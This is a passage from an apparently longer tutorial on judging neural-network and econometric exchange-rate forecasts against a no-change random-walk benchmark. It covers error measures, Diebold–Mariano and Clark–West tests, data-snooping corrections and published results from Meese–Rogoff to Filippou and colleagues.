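Every method has a correlation of 0.997, which would be remarkable for a forecast of changes but doesn't distinguish the methods here. None of the 24 designs had a lower average RMSE than the no-change forecast. The best of 180 runs of the simplest networks did have a lower RMSE, 52.99, so a paper that reported only its best run could have claimed to beat the no-change forecast.

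Sitaula and Opitz also warn against smoothing the actual prices before measuring errors against them. They estimate that this lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points without making the forecasts any closer to real prices.

A price chart can make a forecast that copies yesterday's price look accurate. The forecast is the true series shifted one day to the right, and on a chart of 966 days that shift is about a thousandth of the width. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains that readers judge the short horizontal distance between the two lines, while the error is the vertical distance. Plotting forecast changes against actual changes avoids this problem, because the points for a no-change forecast all lie on the line where the forecast change is zero.

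Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, has the same defect when applied to levels. It divides each error by the actual price, but the size of a price has little to do with how hard its changes are to forecast. A model with a MAPE of only 0.84% is still less accurate by this measure than a no-change forecast with a MAPE of 0.82%.

MAPE causes further trouble with interest rates. An error of a quarter of a percentage point counts as 5% when the rate is 5% and as 50% when it is 0.5%, and the measure is undefined at zero. MAPE also treats high and low forecasts differently. Forecasting 50 when the outcome is 100 is a 50% error, but forecasting 100 when the outcome is 50 is a 100% error. For prices, measuring errors in logarithms avoids this asymmetry.

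### A case from the Canadian dollar

Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, had a language model label 927 news articles about American and Canadian monetary policy, then used the labels and market data to forecast the hourly US dollar/Canadian dollar rate from June 2024 to June 2026. Their models were combinations of decision trees, not neural networks, but the measurement problem is the same. They trained the models on the level of the rate.

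| Horizon | Level R², best model | Level R², no change | RMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.915 | 0.999 | 8.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.904 | 0.997 | 5.4 |
| 8 hours | 0.889 | 0.992 | 3.6 |
| 24 hours | 0.844 | 0.976 | 2.6 |

The model's typical error was more than eight times that of the no-change forecast, despite its high level R² of 0.915. The last column is calculated from the normalised errors that Kodeih and colleagues published. Readers can also calculate it from the two R² values, since the squared RMSE ratio equals (1 − R² of the model) / (1 − R² of the no-change forecast). They can use the same formula for a paper that reports only a level R² if they compute the no-change R² for the same dates.

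Kodeih and colleagues state that no model beat the random walk. They wanted to find out which news signals help, so they measured how much the level R² fell when they removed a signal. Removing the most useful one, a marker for hours with policy news, lowered it by 0.012. The models trailed the random walk by 0.08 to 0.13, so a signal could improve them by 0.012 and still add nothing to the information in the latest exchange rate.

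### The argument over direction and profit

The models of Kodeih and colleagues did better on direction, with accuracies of 63% to 67%, and some economists think this is how forecasts should be judged. Two of them, Imad Moosa and Kelly Burns, argue in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* that the random walk wins only on the size of the errors. Exchange rates usually change little from one period to the next, so a forecast of no change has a small error, which they consider almost impossible for a model to beat. They also find it odd that firms would pay for forecasts if a free one were better.

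Moosa and Burns (2014), in *A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle*, used the same currencies, periods and estimation methods as Meese and Rogoff. The models still had a higher RMSE than the random walk, but they beat it on direction, trading profit and a score that combines size and direction. Burns (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, let the models' coefficients change over time. This reduced their errors to about the size of the random walk's, and the models again beat it on direction and profit.

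Cheung, Chinn and Garcia-Pascual (2005) found a similar split in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, which compared 216 combinations of model, currency, horizon and test period. On mean squared error, 2 were significantly better than the no-change forecast and 63 were significantly worse. On direction, 50 were right significantly more than half the time and 23 significantly less. Those 50 were concentrated at long horizons, with 22 at five years and 10 at one quarter. Cheung and colleagues treat the two criteria as complementary.

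Whether a model can beat the no-change forecast depends on what share of the changes is predictable, not on how large they are. If every change in a series were ten times as large, the model's forecast changes and errors could grow by the same factor, leaving the RMSE ratio the same.

Real skill at predicting direction can also lower RMSE. Suppose a forecaster gets the direction of a currency right 55% of the time, equally often for large and small moves, and monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%. The average absolute change is then 2.4%. Forecasting a change of 0.24% in the predicted direction gives an R² of 0.64%, and so a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast. Models that beat the random walk on direction but not on RMSE must therefore be forecasting changes that are too large, or getting the direction right mainly when the moves are small. Shrinking the forecasts fixes the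 first problem, but the second can't be detected from directional accuracy alone. For example, a trader who gains 1% in each of eleven months and loses 12% in the twelfth has a directional accuracy of 92% but has lost money.

A steady trend also inflates directional accuracy. The S&P 500 rises by an average of 0.57% a month with a standard deviation of 4.2%, so a forecast that always predicts a rise will be right about 55% of the time at one month, 63% at six and 68% at twelve. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) describes a forecasting model for shares that appeared to be right about 80% of the time at six months, until the researchers allowed for a rising market. It recommends subtracting the accuracy of an always-up forecast on the same dates from the model's accuracy.

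A related check adds the share of rises forecast correctly to the share of falls forecast correctly and subtracts 1. Forecasts that always have the same sign score zero. *DSTNet* (2026) applied this check to a network's S&P 500 forecasts after removing their average bias, and found that they were right on 98% of down days but only 2% of up days.

Even this check can fail if the data contain artificial zeros. Kodeih and colleagues filled the hours when the currency market was closed with the last known rate, and counted "no change" together with "down". Suppose that the market is closed for 48 hours a week, and that a rule predicts "not up" if the market will stay closed from the forecast origin to the hour forecast, and "up" otherwise. The trading calendar is public, so anyone could apply this rule. Given the share of rises in their test data, it would score as follows:

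| Horizon | Accuracy of their best model | Accuracy of the rule | Average of the two shares, best model | Average of the two shares, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66% | 65% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 hours | 65% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 66% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 24 hours | 63% | 65% | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The two shares are the proportion of rises forecast correctly and the proportion of other outcomes forecast correctly. The models' inputs included recent rates and volatility, which indicate when the market is closed and can indicate how long it has been closed. The models' directional success could therefore come entirely from weekends. Rerunning the test on open hours alone would show whether it does.

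Profit is closer to what a trader wants, and it takes the size of moves into account. In the example of 55% accuracy, the average gain is 0.24% a month, or 2.9% a year, so a forecast with an R² below 1% can be useful. But that gain is before trading costs, and the annual standard deviation is 10.4%. A high return may also be compensation for risk, which is consistent with an efficient market. The no-change forecast is useful to a trader too, because if exchange rates are not expected to move, the currency with the higher interest rate is the better one to hold. A model's profit should be compared with the profit from holding that currency, after costs and at the same level of risk.

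### What to report at each horizon

The next table gives the scores of forecasts with no skill in a monthly test that starts with 309 one-month forecasts. The first two columns of scores are for the no-change forecast on a random walk, and the last is for an always-up forecast of the S&P 500.

| Horizon | Level R² | MASE, scaled by one-month changes | Directional accuracy, always up |
|---|---|---|---|
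| 1 month | 98% | 1.0 | 55% |
| 6 months | 88% | 2.4 | 63% |
| 12 months | 76% | 3.5 | 68% |

These measures all vary with the horizon, but the no-change forecast has an RMSE ratio of 1 at every horizon. The RMSE ratio should therefore be the main measure, with the no-change RMSE beside it in per cent or percentage points so that readers can see how large the errors are. The same row should include the MAE ratio and the number of forecasts.

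At one month, the ratio needs three decimal places, because it rounds to 1.00 whether the R² is 0.9% or zero. Directional accuracy should appear next to the share of rises in the test period. At six and twelve months, it helps to add the ratio against a random walk with drift, because a trend can make a model look better on squared error as well as on direction. Cheung and colleagues found that the models did somewhat better against the no-change forecast when they shortened their test to 1993–2000, and they attribute this to the dollar's long rise.

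The results table needs a separate row for each horizon. For a random walk, the one-month horizon contributes only about 1% of the total squared error over horizons of one to twelve months, while the last four months contribute more than half. A single average would therefore measure almost nothing about the accuracy of the one-month forecasts.

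## Testing whether the difference is more than luck

An RMSE ratio below 1 shows only that a network had smaller errors than the no-change forecast in one test period. Even if two forecasts are equally good, one will almost always have a lower RMSE over a finite test period. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

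Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed the usual test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*. It needs only the errors of the two forecasts, and it works with almost any measure of how bad an error is. The steps below use squared errors and take the no-change forecast as the benchmark.

1. For each of the N test forecasts, compute the loss difference, which is the squared error of the no-change forecast minus that of the network:

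   d = y² − (y − f)²

   It is positive when the network did better.
2. Average the loss differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate the variance ω² that determines how much d̄ varies by chance. At a horizon of h months,

   ω² = γ(0) + 2·[γ(1) + γ(2) + … + γ(h−1)]

   where γ(0) is the variance of d and γ(j) is the covariance between values of d that are j months apart. At one month only γ(0) remains.
4. Divide the average by its standard error:

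   DM = d̄ / (ω/√N)

   If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time in a large sample.
5. In short samples ω² tends to come out too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) dealt with this in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors* by multiplying DM by

   √[ (N + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/N) / N ]

   and taking the critical value from a t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom.

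The correction hardly matters for 309 one-month forecasts, where the factor is 0.998. For twelve-month forecasts, the factor is 0.96 when there are 298 and 0.74 when there are only 44.

Diebold (2012) points out in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that any regression program can produce the statistic by regressing the loss difference on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. The only assumption is that the loss difference has a stable average, variance and autocorrelation. Diebold concedes that no economic series satisfies this exactly, and recommends plotting the loss difference to look for trends and breaks.

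### Why overlapping forecasts need special care

Neighbouring twelve-month forecasts share eleven months of news, so if a currency jumps in June, twelve forecasts in a row miss because of the same surprise. Suppose that monthly changes are independent and that the network's forecast moves slowly. The loss differences j months apart then have a correlation of 1 − j/12, and

ω² = γ(0) · [1 + 2·(11/12 + 10/12 + … + 1/12)] = 12 · γ(0)

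The true standard error is √12, or about 3.5, times the one a forecaster gets by treating the forecasts as independent. When there is no gain, a test that ignores the overlap finds a significant one 32% of the time instead of 5%, and 25% of the time at six months.

Step 3 allows for the overlap, but at a twelve-month horizon it requires eleven covariances, which are poorly estimated when the test period is short. The resulting variance estimate can be negative, which leaves no standard error. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) describes a simulation modelled on euro-area inflation forecasts. With 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead, the estimate was negative about a third of the time. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but that makes the statistic infinite,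 so a two-sided test always rejects equal accuracy.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020) recommend another estimate of ω² in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*. It uses the strength of the slowest cycles in the loss difference. For each cycle j from 1 to m, compute

A(j) = (1/N) · { [Σ d(t)·cos(2πjt/N)]² + [Σ d(t)·sin(2πjt/N)]² }

The estimate of ω² is the average of the m values and can't be negative. Here m is set to the cube root of N, rounded down, and the critical value comes from a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For 298 forecasts, m is 6 and the one-sided 5% critical value is 1.78, compared with 1.645 under the normal distribution.

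Harvey and colleagues compared the two methods at a horizon of six periods, using strongly correlated errors and a two-sided test that should reject 10% of the time:

| Number of forecasts | Share with a negative ω² in step 3 | False rejections, corrected Diebold–Mariano test | False rejections, Coroneo–Iacone method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| 32 | 2% | 16% | 11% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 14% | 10% |

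The third column counts a negative ω² as no rejection. At a horizon of one period, the ordinary corrected test is accurate and detects real differences more often than the newer method.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Coroneo and Iacone compared the median forecast of American professional forecasters with a no-change forecast. For the unemployment rate from 2007 to 2016, a sample of 40 quarterly forecasts, the professionals were significantly more accurate at almost every horizon under the standard test at the 10% level. With the newer method, almost none of these results remained significant.

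No method works well with only three or four separate spans. With 44 twelve-month forecasts, the number in Meese and Rogoff's original study, m is 3 and the cycles last 44, 22 and 15 months. Overlapping twelve-month changes average out most of a 15-month cycle, so under the assumptions above the estimated variance is about 40% of the true variance, and the statistic is about 1.5 times as large as it should be. With 298 forecasts, it is about 4% too large.

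Meese and Rogoff (1985) developed an early test for overlapping forecasts in *Was It Real?* and applied it to the 44 months from November 1980 to June 1984. This time some of the economic models had a lower RMSE than the random walk, but the clearest gain, for the dollar/yen rate, was not quite statistically significant.

### The handicap of a model that contains the benchmark

A network contains the no-change forecast as a special case, but when changes are unpredictable, estimation noise keeps it from matching that forecast exactly. Expanding the loss difference shows how the noise affects the test:

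d = y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f²

If nothing known when the forecast is made helps predict y, the product yf averages zero, so the average of d is minus the average of f², which is negative. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore centred below zero, and the test rarely rejects. In the 48 simulated settings in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006), the test should have rejected 10% of the time but typically rejected less than 1% of the time.

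Their remedy is to add the noise term back:

c = d + f² = 2yf

The Clark–West statistic is the average of c divided by its standard error, and only large positive values count as evidence. In the same simulations, the test rejected between 5% and 10% of the time, with a median of 8%. Clark and West derived their results for linear regressions, but the adjustment is also reasonable for a network when the benchmark is the no-change forecast. In that case, as long as changes are unpredictable, the average of c is zero for any forecast that uses only past information, linear or not. At six and twelve months, the standard error needs the same care as in the Diebold–Mariano test.

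A Clark–West rejection means that the forecasts and the outcomes tend to move together, and therefore that some predictability exists. It does not mean that the forecasts as issued were more accurate than no change. The statistic doesn't change if someone multiplies every forecast by the same positive number. Suppose that 1% of the variance of a currency's changes is predictable and that a network always forecasts three times the true expected change. Its out-of-sample R² is

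2 × 3 × 1% − 3² × 1% = −3%

so it is clearly worse than the no-change forecast, but its Clark–West statistic is identical to that of a perfect forecaster.

This also happens with real data. Clark and West forecast American output growth from 1985 to 2004, with and without an index of economic activity. When they trained the regressions on a rolling window, the mean squared error was 3.93 with the index and 3.89 without it. After the adjustment, the statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5% level. The index contained useful information, but estimating its effect added more error than the information removed.

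A Diebold–Mariano rejection supports the stronger claim. Todd Clark wrote on the *DMARIANO* page of Estima's statistical software support forum that the test is conservative at short horizons, so a rejection in favour of the larger model is a good sign that its forecasts are more accurate. A forecaster should report both tests. If only Clark–West rejects, shrinking the larger model's forecasts towards the random walk's may make them more accurate than the random walk, but the shrunken forecasts need to be tested on a new period.

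The Diebold–Mariano statistic is also unreliable when a heavy penalty pushes a network's output close to zero, because the loss difference is then tiny in every month and the statistic divides one number close to zero by another. To address this, *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) adds a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator.

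Diebold objects to using any of these tests to compare models, because testing whether an input has any predictive content on the whole sample uses more data than testing on the test period alone. This argument is strong for small regressions, where exact full-sample tests exist, but weaker for a network with a thousand weights, where no comparably simple test exists. It does not apply to someone who wants to know how accurate a particular set of forecasts was.

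### How many months a test needs

Suppose that a forecaster knows the expected change μ exactly, so that f = μ and y = μ + ε, where ε is news. Let s be the predictable share of the variance σ² of y. The two quantities to average are

d = μ² + 2με

c = 2μ² + 2με

The averages are sσ² for d and 2sσ² for c. For small s, nearly all the variation in both comes from the term 2με, whose standard deviation is about 2√s·σ². Dividing each average by its standard error over N months gives

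expected Diebold–Mariano statistic ≈ ½·√(N·s)

expected Clark–West statistic ≈ √(N·s)

With s = 1%, the Diebold–Mariano statistic averages 1.645 after about 1,080 months, or 90 years, and the Clark–West statistic does so after about 270 months. A statistic that averages 1.645 exceeds that value, and so is significant, only half the time. The last two columns give the months needed for a significant result four times out of five.

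| Predictable share | Diebold–Mariano averages 1.645 | Clark–West averages 1.645 | Diebold–Mariano, 4 times out of 5 | Clark–West, 4 times out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,160 | 540 | 4,950 | 1,240 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 270 | 2,470 | 620 |
| 2% | 540 | 135 | 1,240 | 310 |
| 5% | 220 | 54 | 490 | 120 |

The major currencies have floated since 1973, which gives about 640 months of data, and a network needs part of that history for training. A Diebold–Mariano test on one currency will therefore usually miss a true predictable share of 1%, so a failure to reject is weak evidence against predictability.

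The two tests can disagree about a good published result for the same reason. Filippou and colleagues measured significance with the Clark–West test, and their combined forecast had an R² of 1.86% across ten currencies. For a single currency with that R², correctly scaled forecasts and 309 test months, the formulas give a Clark–West statistic of about 2.4, which is significant at the 1% level, and a Diebold–Mariano statistic of about 1.2, which is not significant even at 10%.

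A real network does worse than the perfect forecaster because its forecasts contain noise. The single network in the earlier averaging example had an expected R² of −0.78% with 1% predictability, so more data push its Diebold–Mariano statistic further below zero. Its Clark–West statistic grows at 60% of the perfect forecaster's rate, and its average reaches 1.645 after about 750 months.

Clark and West's simulations also show how hard it is to detect a weak predictor. They generated monthly share returns with a real but weak predictor, trained the forecasting model on 120 months and tested it on 360. At the 10% level, their test detected the predictor in 19% of samples, while the unadjusted test detected it in 3%. They put the predictable share of the variance in returns at about 5%, but the parameters they list imply 0.17%, which fits the low detection rates much better.

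A longer horizon does not make predictability easier to detect. Even if the predictable share rises from 1% at one month to 11% at twelve, the expected Clark–West statistic is about √(25 × 0.11) = 1.7 over 25 separate twelve-month spans, compared with √(309 × 0.01) = 1.8 for one-month forecasts over the 309 months of the same test period.

### Many networks and one winner

All these calculations are for a single forecast that the forecaster chose in advance. Someone who trains many networks and tests the best one needs a much higher hurdle. The following figures are for networks with no skill whose Clark–West statistics are unrelated to one another:

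| Networks tried | Chance that at least one exceeds 1.645 | Average of the highest statistic | Hurdle for a true 5% test of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 1.645 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 2.57 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 | 3.28 |

If 100 networks with no skill are tested, the best will usually look significant at the 1% level. Requiring a higher test statistic to guard against this also makes real skill harder to confirm. If 1% of the variance of monthly changes were predictable, a perfect forecast of that part would need about 1,080 months of data for the Clark–West statistic to average 3.28, compared with about 270 months for it to average 1.64.

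Networks trained on the same data usually produce similar forecasts, so a hundred of them may amount to only ten or twenty independent attempts, which would make the hurdles in the table too strict. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) solves this with a test of whether the best of all the models tried is better than the benchmark.

1. Record the loss difference d in every test month for every network tried, including the discarded ones.
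2. Multiply each network's average by √N and take the largest result. Call it V.
3. Build an artificial test period of N months from the real one. Start at a random month and keep adding the following month, but with a small fixed probability jump to a new random month each time. Use the same months for every network, which preserves the similarity between them.
4. For each network, subtract its real average from its average in the artificial period and multiply by √N. Take the largest result.
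5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest result exceeds V.

Subtracting the real averages in step 4 simulates the case where every network is exactly as good as the benchmark. The distribution of the largest result then shows how much the best network could appear to beat the benchmark by luck alone. The runs of consecutive months preserve the correlation between neighbouring errors, so for twelve-month forecasts they should on average be longer than twelve months. The procedure takes little computation because the networks do not have to be retrained.

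Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, was designed to fix a weakness in the reality check. White's procedure treats every network as if it were as good as the benchmark, even one that lost badly, so adding a few erratic networks makes it harder for good ones to pass. Hansen's test divides each network's average by its own standard error, which keeps erratic networks from dominating the maximum. It also keeps the poor measured performance of clear losers instead of raising it to zero. In a test of 309 months, a clear loser is a network whose statistic is below about −1.87. A preregistered study of futures prices used Hansen's test to compare pretrained time-series models.

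Both procedures use the loss difference d, so they still put models that contain the benchmark at a disadvantage. With c in place of d, they test whether any network's forecasts contain a signal. Neither can correct for networks that the forecaster tried but did not record, or for other researchers' attempts on the same data.

### Variation across random starts

Choosing the best of several random starts on the test data is also a search, and it can raise the measured R² substantially. For the network whose expected R² is −0.78%, with errors correlated at 0.4 across starts, differences between the runs' forecasts typically move the measured R² over 309 months by about 1.2 percentage points. The best of ten runs will then have an R² of about +1.0%, even though each run is expected to do worse than the no-change forecast.

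The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of runs in advance, average their forecasts, and test the average as a single forecast. If a forecaster picks one run by its test error, the reality check should include all the runs.

Training the network many times doesn't add evidence about the market. Thirty runs over 309 months give 9,270 errors, but all thirty runs forecast the same 309 months, so a test that treats the errors as independent will greatly overstate significance. If all thirty beat the no-change forecast, training is stable, but they may have won only because of what happened in those particular months. The result needs both a small spread across runs and a small standard error across months.

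### Wins that come from one episode

An average over the whole test can hide the fact that the entire gain came from a few months. Suppose that a currency's monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3% in 297 months and 9% in the other twelve. A network forecasts no change in the quiet months and has an R² of 7% in the turbulent ones. Because the turbulent months contribute so much to the squared errors, its R² over all 309 months is 1.9%. A network with the same small advantage every month would also have an R² of 1.9%, but the test statistics differ:

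| Source of the gain | R² over 309 months | Expected Diebold–Mariano | Expected Clark–West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month equally | 1.9% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Twelve turbulent months only | 1.9% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The standard error reveals part of the problem, but a normal approximation is unreliable when twelve months determine the result.

Gains in turbulent periods can still be real. Filippou and colleagues found that their forecasts gained most in turbulent markets such as the 2008 crisis, and they attribute this to a closer link between exchange rates and fundamentals at those times. If they are right, the network will help again in the next crisis. But the evidence for this then depends on the number of separate crises since 1995, which is much smaller than 309.

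Meese and Rogoff acknowledged in 1985 that an economic model could strongly outperform the random walk for a particular currency over some shorter periods. They took this as a sign that the relations were unstable. The start of the test period can similarly affect the result. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, Smetanina (2018) lists the two main problems of out-of-sample tests as the arbitrary choice of where to split the sample and low power.

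The fluctuation test of Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi (2010) looks for changes in relative accuracy over time. It moves a window through the test period and calculates for each position

F = (sum of d over the window) / (ω·√m)

where m is now the number of months in the window and ω comes from the whole test. Because the largest of many values is high by chance, the critical value is higher than usual. For a window of 30% of the test period it is about 3.0 in a two-sided 5% test, instead of 1.96. A value of F above 3.0 means that the network was better at least in that part of the sample. The theory requires a training window of fixed length, so the test does not suit a network that trains on an expanding history.

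For monthly exchange rates the test will seldom reject. With 309 months and a window of 93, F would average 3.0 for a perfect forecaster only if about 40% of the variance in the window were predictable. The ordinary test cannot fully replace it, because Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the ordinary test rejects too rarely when the average loss difference changes over time. The usual estimate of ω treats those changes as noise.

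A plot of the monthly loss differences, added up over time, is often more informative than either test. The line rises while the network is ahead. A steady advantage produces an irregular but persistent climb, while an advantage from a single episode produces one step with flat or falling stretches on either side. The forecaster can then recalculate the RMSE ratio without the network's best twelve months. Removing the best months always makes a network look worse, so a fair comparison also needs the ratio without its twelve worst months.

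## Results for exchange rates at one, six and twelve months

Meese and Rogoff had tested only linear models, so economists soon tried nonlinear ones. Diebold and Nason (1990), in *Nonparametric exchange rate prediction?*, forecast ten dollar exchange rates with a method that uses the data to determine the shape of the relation between past and future changes. It did not forecast better than the random walk. Neural networks were the next flexible method that economists tested carefully.

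### The first networks

Kuan and Liu forecast five currencies against the dollar one day ahead, using daily prices from March 1980 to January 1985. For each currency they estimated thirty ordinary networks and thirty recurrent ones, which keep a running memory of past inputs. They kept the three of each kind with the smallest errors when each day's forecast used only weights estimated from earlier days. They then tested these networks on the last 50, 100 and 150 days. The table gives the results over the last 150 days for the top-ranked ordinary network.

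| Currency | Out-of-sample R² against the random walk | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| British pound | 1.7% | 62% |
| German mark | 0.7% | 58% |
| Japanese yen | 0.3% | 58% |
| Canadian dollar | −0.2% | 49% |
| Swiss franc | −0.7% | 58% |

None of the selected networks had a squared error significantly different from the random walk's in any test period. A linear regression on the previous day's change did better on the yen, with a significant R² of 2.0% over the same 150 days, but its advantage was not significant over the last 50.

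Kuan and Liu were more hopeful about forecasting direction, because about 60% of the forecasts had the right sign for every currency except the Canadian dollar. Their test compared this share with 50%. But the dollar rose strongly in late 1984, so a forecaster who predicted a stronger dollar every day would also have been right more than half the time. In the last 50 days, four of the six networks selected for the pound were right on exactly 72% of days. They would have matched like this if each had forecast a falling pound every day.

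The 1995 journal version was more favourable and reported significantly lower errors for some networks on certain currencies. In *A Cross-Validation Analysis of Neural Network Out-of-Sample Performance in Exchange Rate Forecasting*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (1999) compared networks with the random walk on four measures at three horizons and judged the networks more robust. The early evidence was mixed, and the test periods were often too short to settle the matter.

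### One month ahead: ten currencies against the dollar

Filippou and colleagues make the strongest current case for a network at one month, with 3,029 forecasts between January 1995 and September 2020. They used month-end exchange rates, so their no-change forecast is the last daily rate and averaging cannot inflate the models' results. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in per cent. The elastic net and the network both use all seventy predictors, and the second column leaves out the sixty products of country characteristics and global variables.

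| Currency | Ordinary regression | Elastic net without products | Elastic net | Network | Average of elastic net and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pound | −14.13 | 0.28 | 3.24 | 3.03 | 3.41 |
| Euro | −11.21 | −0.50 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| Danish krone | −5.78 | 1.02 | 2.23 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| New Zealand dollar | −8.22 | 0.21 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 2.19 |
| Swedish krona | −3.35 | −0.20 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
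| Norwegian krone | −3.21 | 0.20 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 1.93 |
| Australian dollar | −3.97 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| Swiss franc | −14.20 | −0.81 | 0.37 | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| Canadian dollar | −19.75 | −3.10 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Japanese yen | −12.36 | −2.01 | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| All ten | −8.74 | −0.29 | 1.51 | 1.74 | 1.86 |

The network beat the no-change forecast for all ten currencies, and the improvement was significant on the Clark–West test for all but those of Canada and Japan. An R² of 1.74% corresponds to an RMSE ratio of 0.991, so the network's typical error was less than 1% smaller than that of the no-change forecast. Even for the pound, the average forecast had an RMSE ratio of 0.983.

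Most of the gain came from the products. Without them, the elastic net was less accurate than a no-change forecast over the ten currencies together. With them, the elastic net, which is a linear regression, had an R² only 0.23 points below the network's, so the network added little. The results therefore support letting the effect of an interest rate change with market conditions more strongly than they support using a network.

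### Why turbulence might make currencies predictable

Filippou and colleagues explain the gain as a "flight to fundamentals". In quiet months, high-interest currencies often fall by less than the theory of efficient markets predicts, and investors profit from the carry trade, borrowing in low-interest currencies and lending in high-interest ones. When markets become turbulent, investors pull out, high-interest currencies drop, and exchange rates move in the direction the theory predicts. A regression with one fixed coefficient averages over both kinds of month and shows almost no relationship.

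Filippou and colleagues measure global currency volatility as the average size of daily moves across 48 currencies. They keep only the part that the previous month's volatility did not predict and multiply it by the interest gap. This lets the effect of the gap on the forecast grow, shrink or change sign from month to month.

This product had the largest coefficient in the elastic net fitted to the whole sample. A one-standard-deviation rise in it raised the dollar's expected gain over the next month by 0.17%. The matching product for the inflation gap had a coefficient of 0.09%, which fits the theory that currencies of high-inflation countries lose value. The gap in dividend yields, not multiplied by another variable, had a coefficient of 0.14%.

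These effects are small. If the ten predictors that the elastic net kept were uncorrelated, its forecasts would have a standard deviation of 0.32%. For a currency whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, the forecasts would account for 1.1% of the variance, about the size of the measured gain. Filippou and colleagues also checked which inputs mattered most in the network and got broadly the same ranking.

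As their first piece of evidence on timing, they regressed the monthly Clark–West differences on the volatility surprise. For the network, the slope was positive for all ten currencies and significant for six. The pooled slope was 2.64 for the network and 8.05 for the elastic net, so the elastic net depended on turbulence about three times as much. Some of this dependence would appear even if the same share of the variance were predictable in every month, because the gain in squared error would still be larger in months with larger moves.

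The second part is more convincing because it uses R², which accounts for the size of the moves. Over 60-month windows that include late 2008, R² was above 6% in many cases. For all ten currencies together, it was positive in nearly every window. But every window that ended in the five years after late 2008 includes that period, so a single episode raises R² in many windows. R² was also fairly high before the crisis for Switzerland, Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, in windows that ended in the early 2000s.

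### Is it forecasting ten currencies or one dollar?

Filippou and colleagues repeated the exercise with the yen and then the Swiss franc in place of the dollar. Forecasts against the yen still worked reasonably well, though less well than against the dollar, and forecasts against the franc were substantially less accurate. Filippou and colleagues leave the reason for these differences to future research.

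One plausible reason is that the models mainly forecast the dollar. In logarithms, the change in the pound against the yen equals the change in the pound against the dollar minus the change in the yen against the dollar, so anything that moves the dollar by the same amount against every currency cancels out. If the network's skill lay in predicting the dollar's general rise or fall, much of it would disappear with another base currency. This fits their observation that the results agree with research on the dollar as a safe haven in bad times.

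If this is right, the ten rows of the table largely reflect the same event. For example, Denmark ties the krone to the euro, so the krone and euro rows are bound to be similar. The pooled significance test allows for currencies that move together in the same month, but a reader who treats the eight significant currencies out of ten as eight separate confirmations overstates the evidence.

### What the forecasts were worth to an investor

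Filippou and colleagues also measured what an investor would have gained. Each month, an American investor with constant risk aversion divides a portfolio between the dollar and foreign currencies, taking a long or short position of at most half the portfolio in any one currency. The expected return on a foreign currency is the gap between its interest rate and the US rate, minus the dollar's forecast rise against it. Under the no-change forecast, that rise is zero, so the investor runs a well-diversified carry trade.

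The gain in the next table is the yearly fee, as a share of the portfolio, that the investor would pay to use the model's forecasts instead of a no-change forecast. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

| Forecast | Gain, 1995–2020 | Gain to August 2008 | Gain from September 2008 | Sharpe ratio to August 2008 | Sharpe ratio from September 2008 |
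|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.50% | 0.89% | 8.46% | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Network | 1.98% | 0.95% | 3.08% | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| Average of the two | 3.04% | 0.82% | 5.44% | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| No change | – | – | – | 1.06 | 0.15 |

The network had a higher R² than the elastic net but less than half its economic value, so ranking two models by squared error can give the opposite order to ranking them by their value to an investor. A dollar invested at the end of 1994 grew to $9.11 with the network, $21.76 with the elastic net and $4.61 with the no-change forecast. Until August 2008, the no-change investor did almost as well as the others. Then the carry trade stopped being profitable, and most of the models' advantage comes from avoiding that failure.

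Filippou and colleagues report that the results hold after accounting for trading costs. Their table misprints the no-change portfolio's volatility over the whole period as 12.39%. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 0.64 and average return of 6.45% imply a volatility of about 10.1%, and the published gains are consistent with that figure.

### How far to trust the one-month result

The test avoids the kinds of look-ahead that matter most for a network. Filippou and colleagues chose the network's settings every 36 months, using the last 30% of the months then available, and allowed for publication delays in inflation and unemployment. However, they used final revised figures for those two series because vintage data begin only in 1999, and they argue that the revisions are small.

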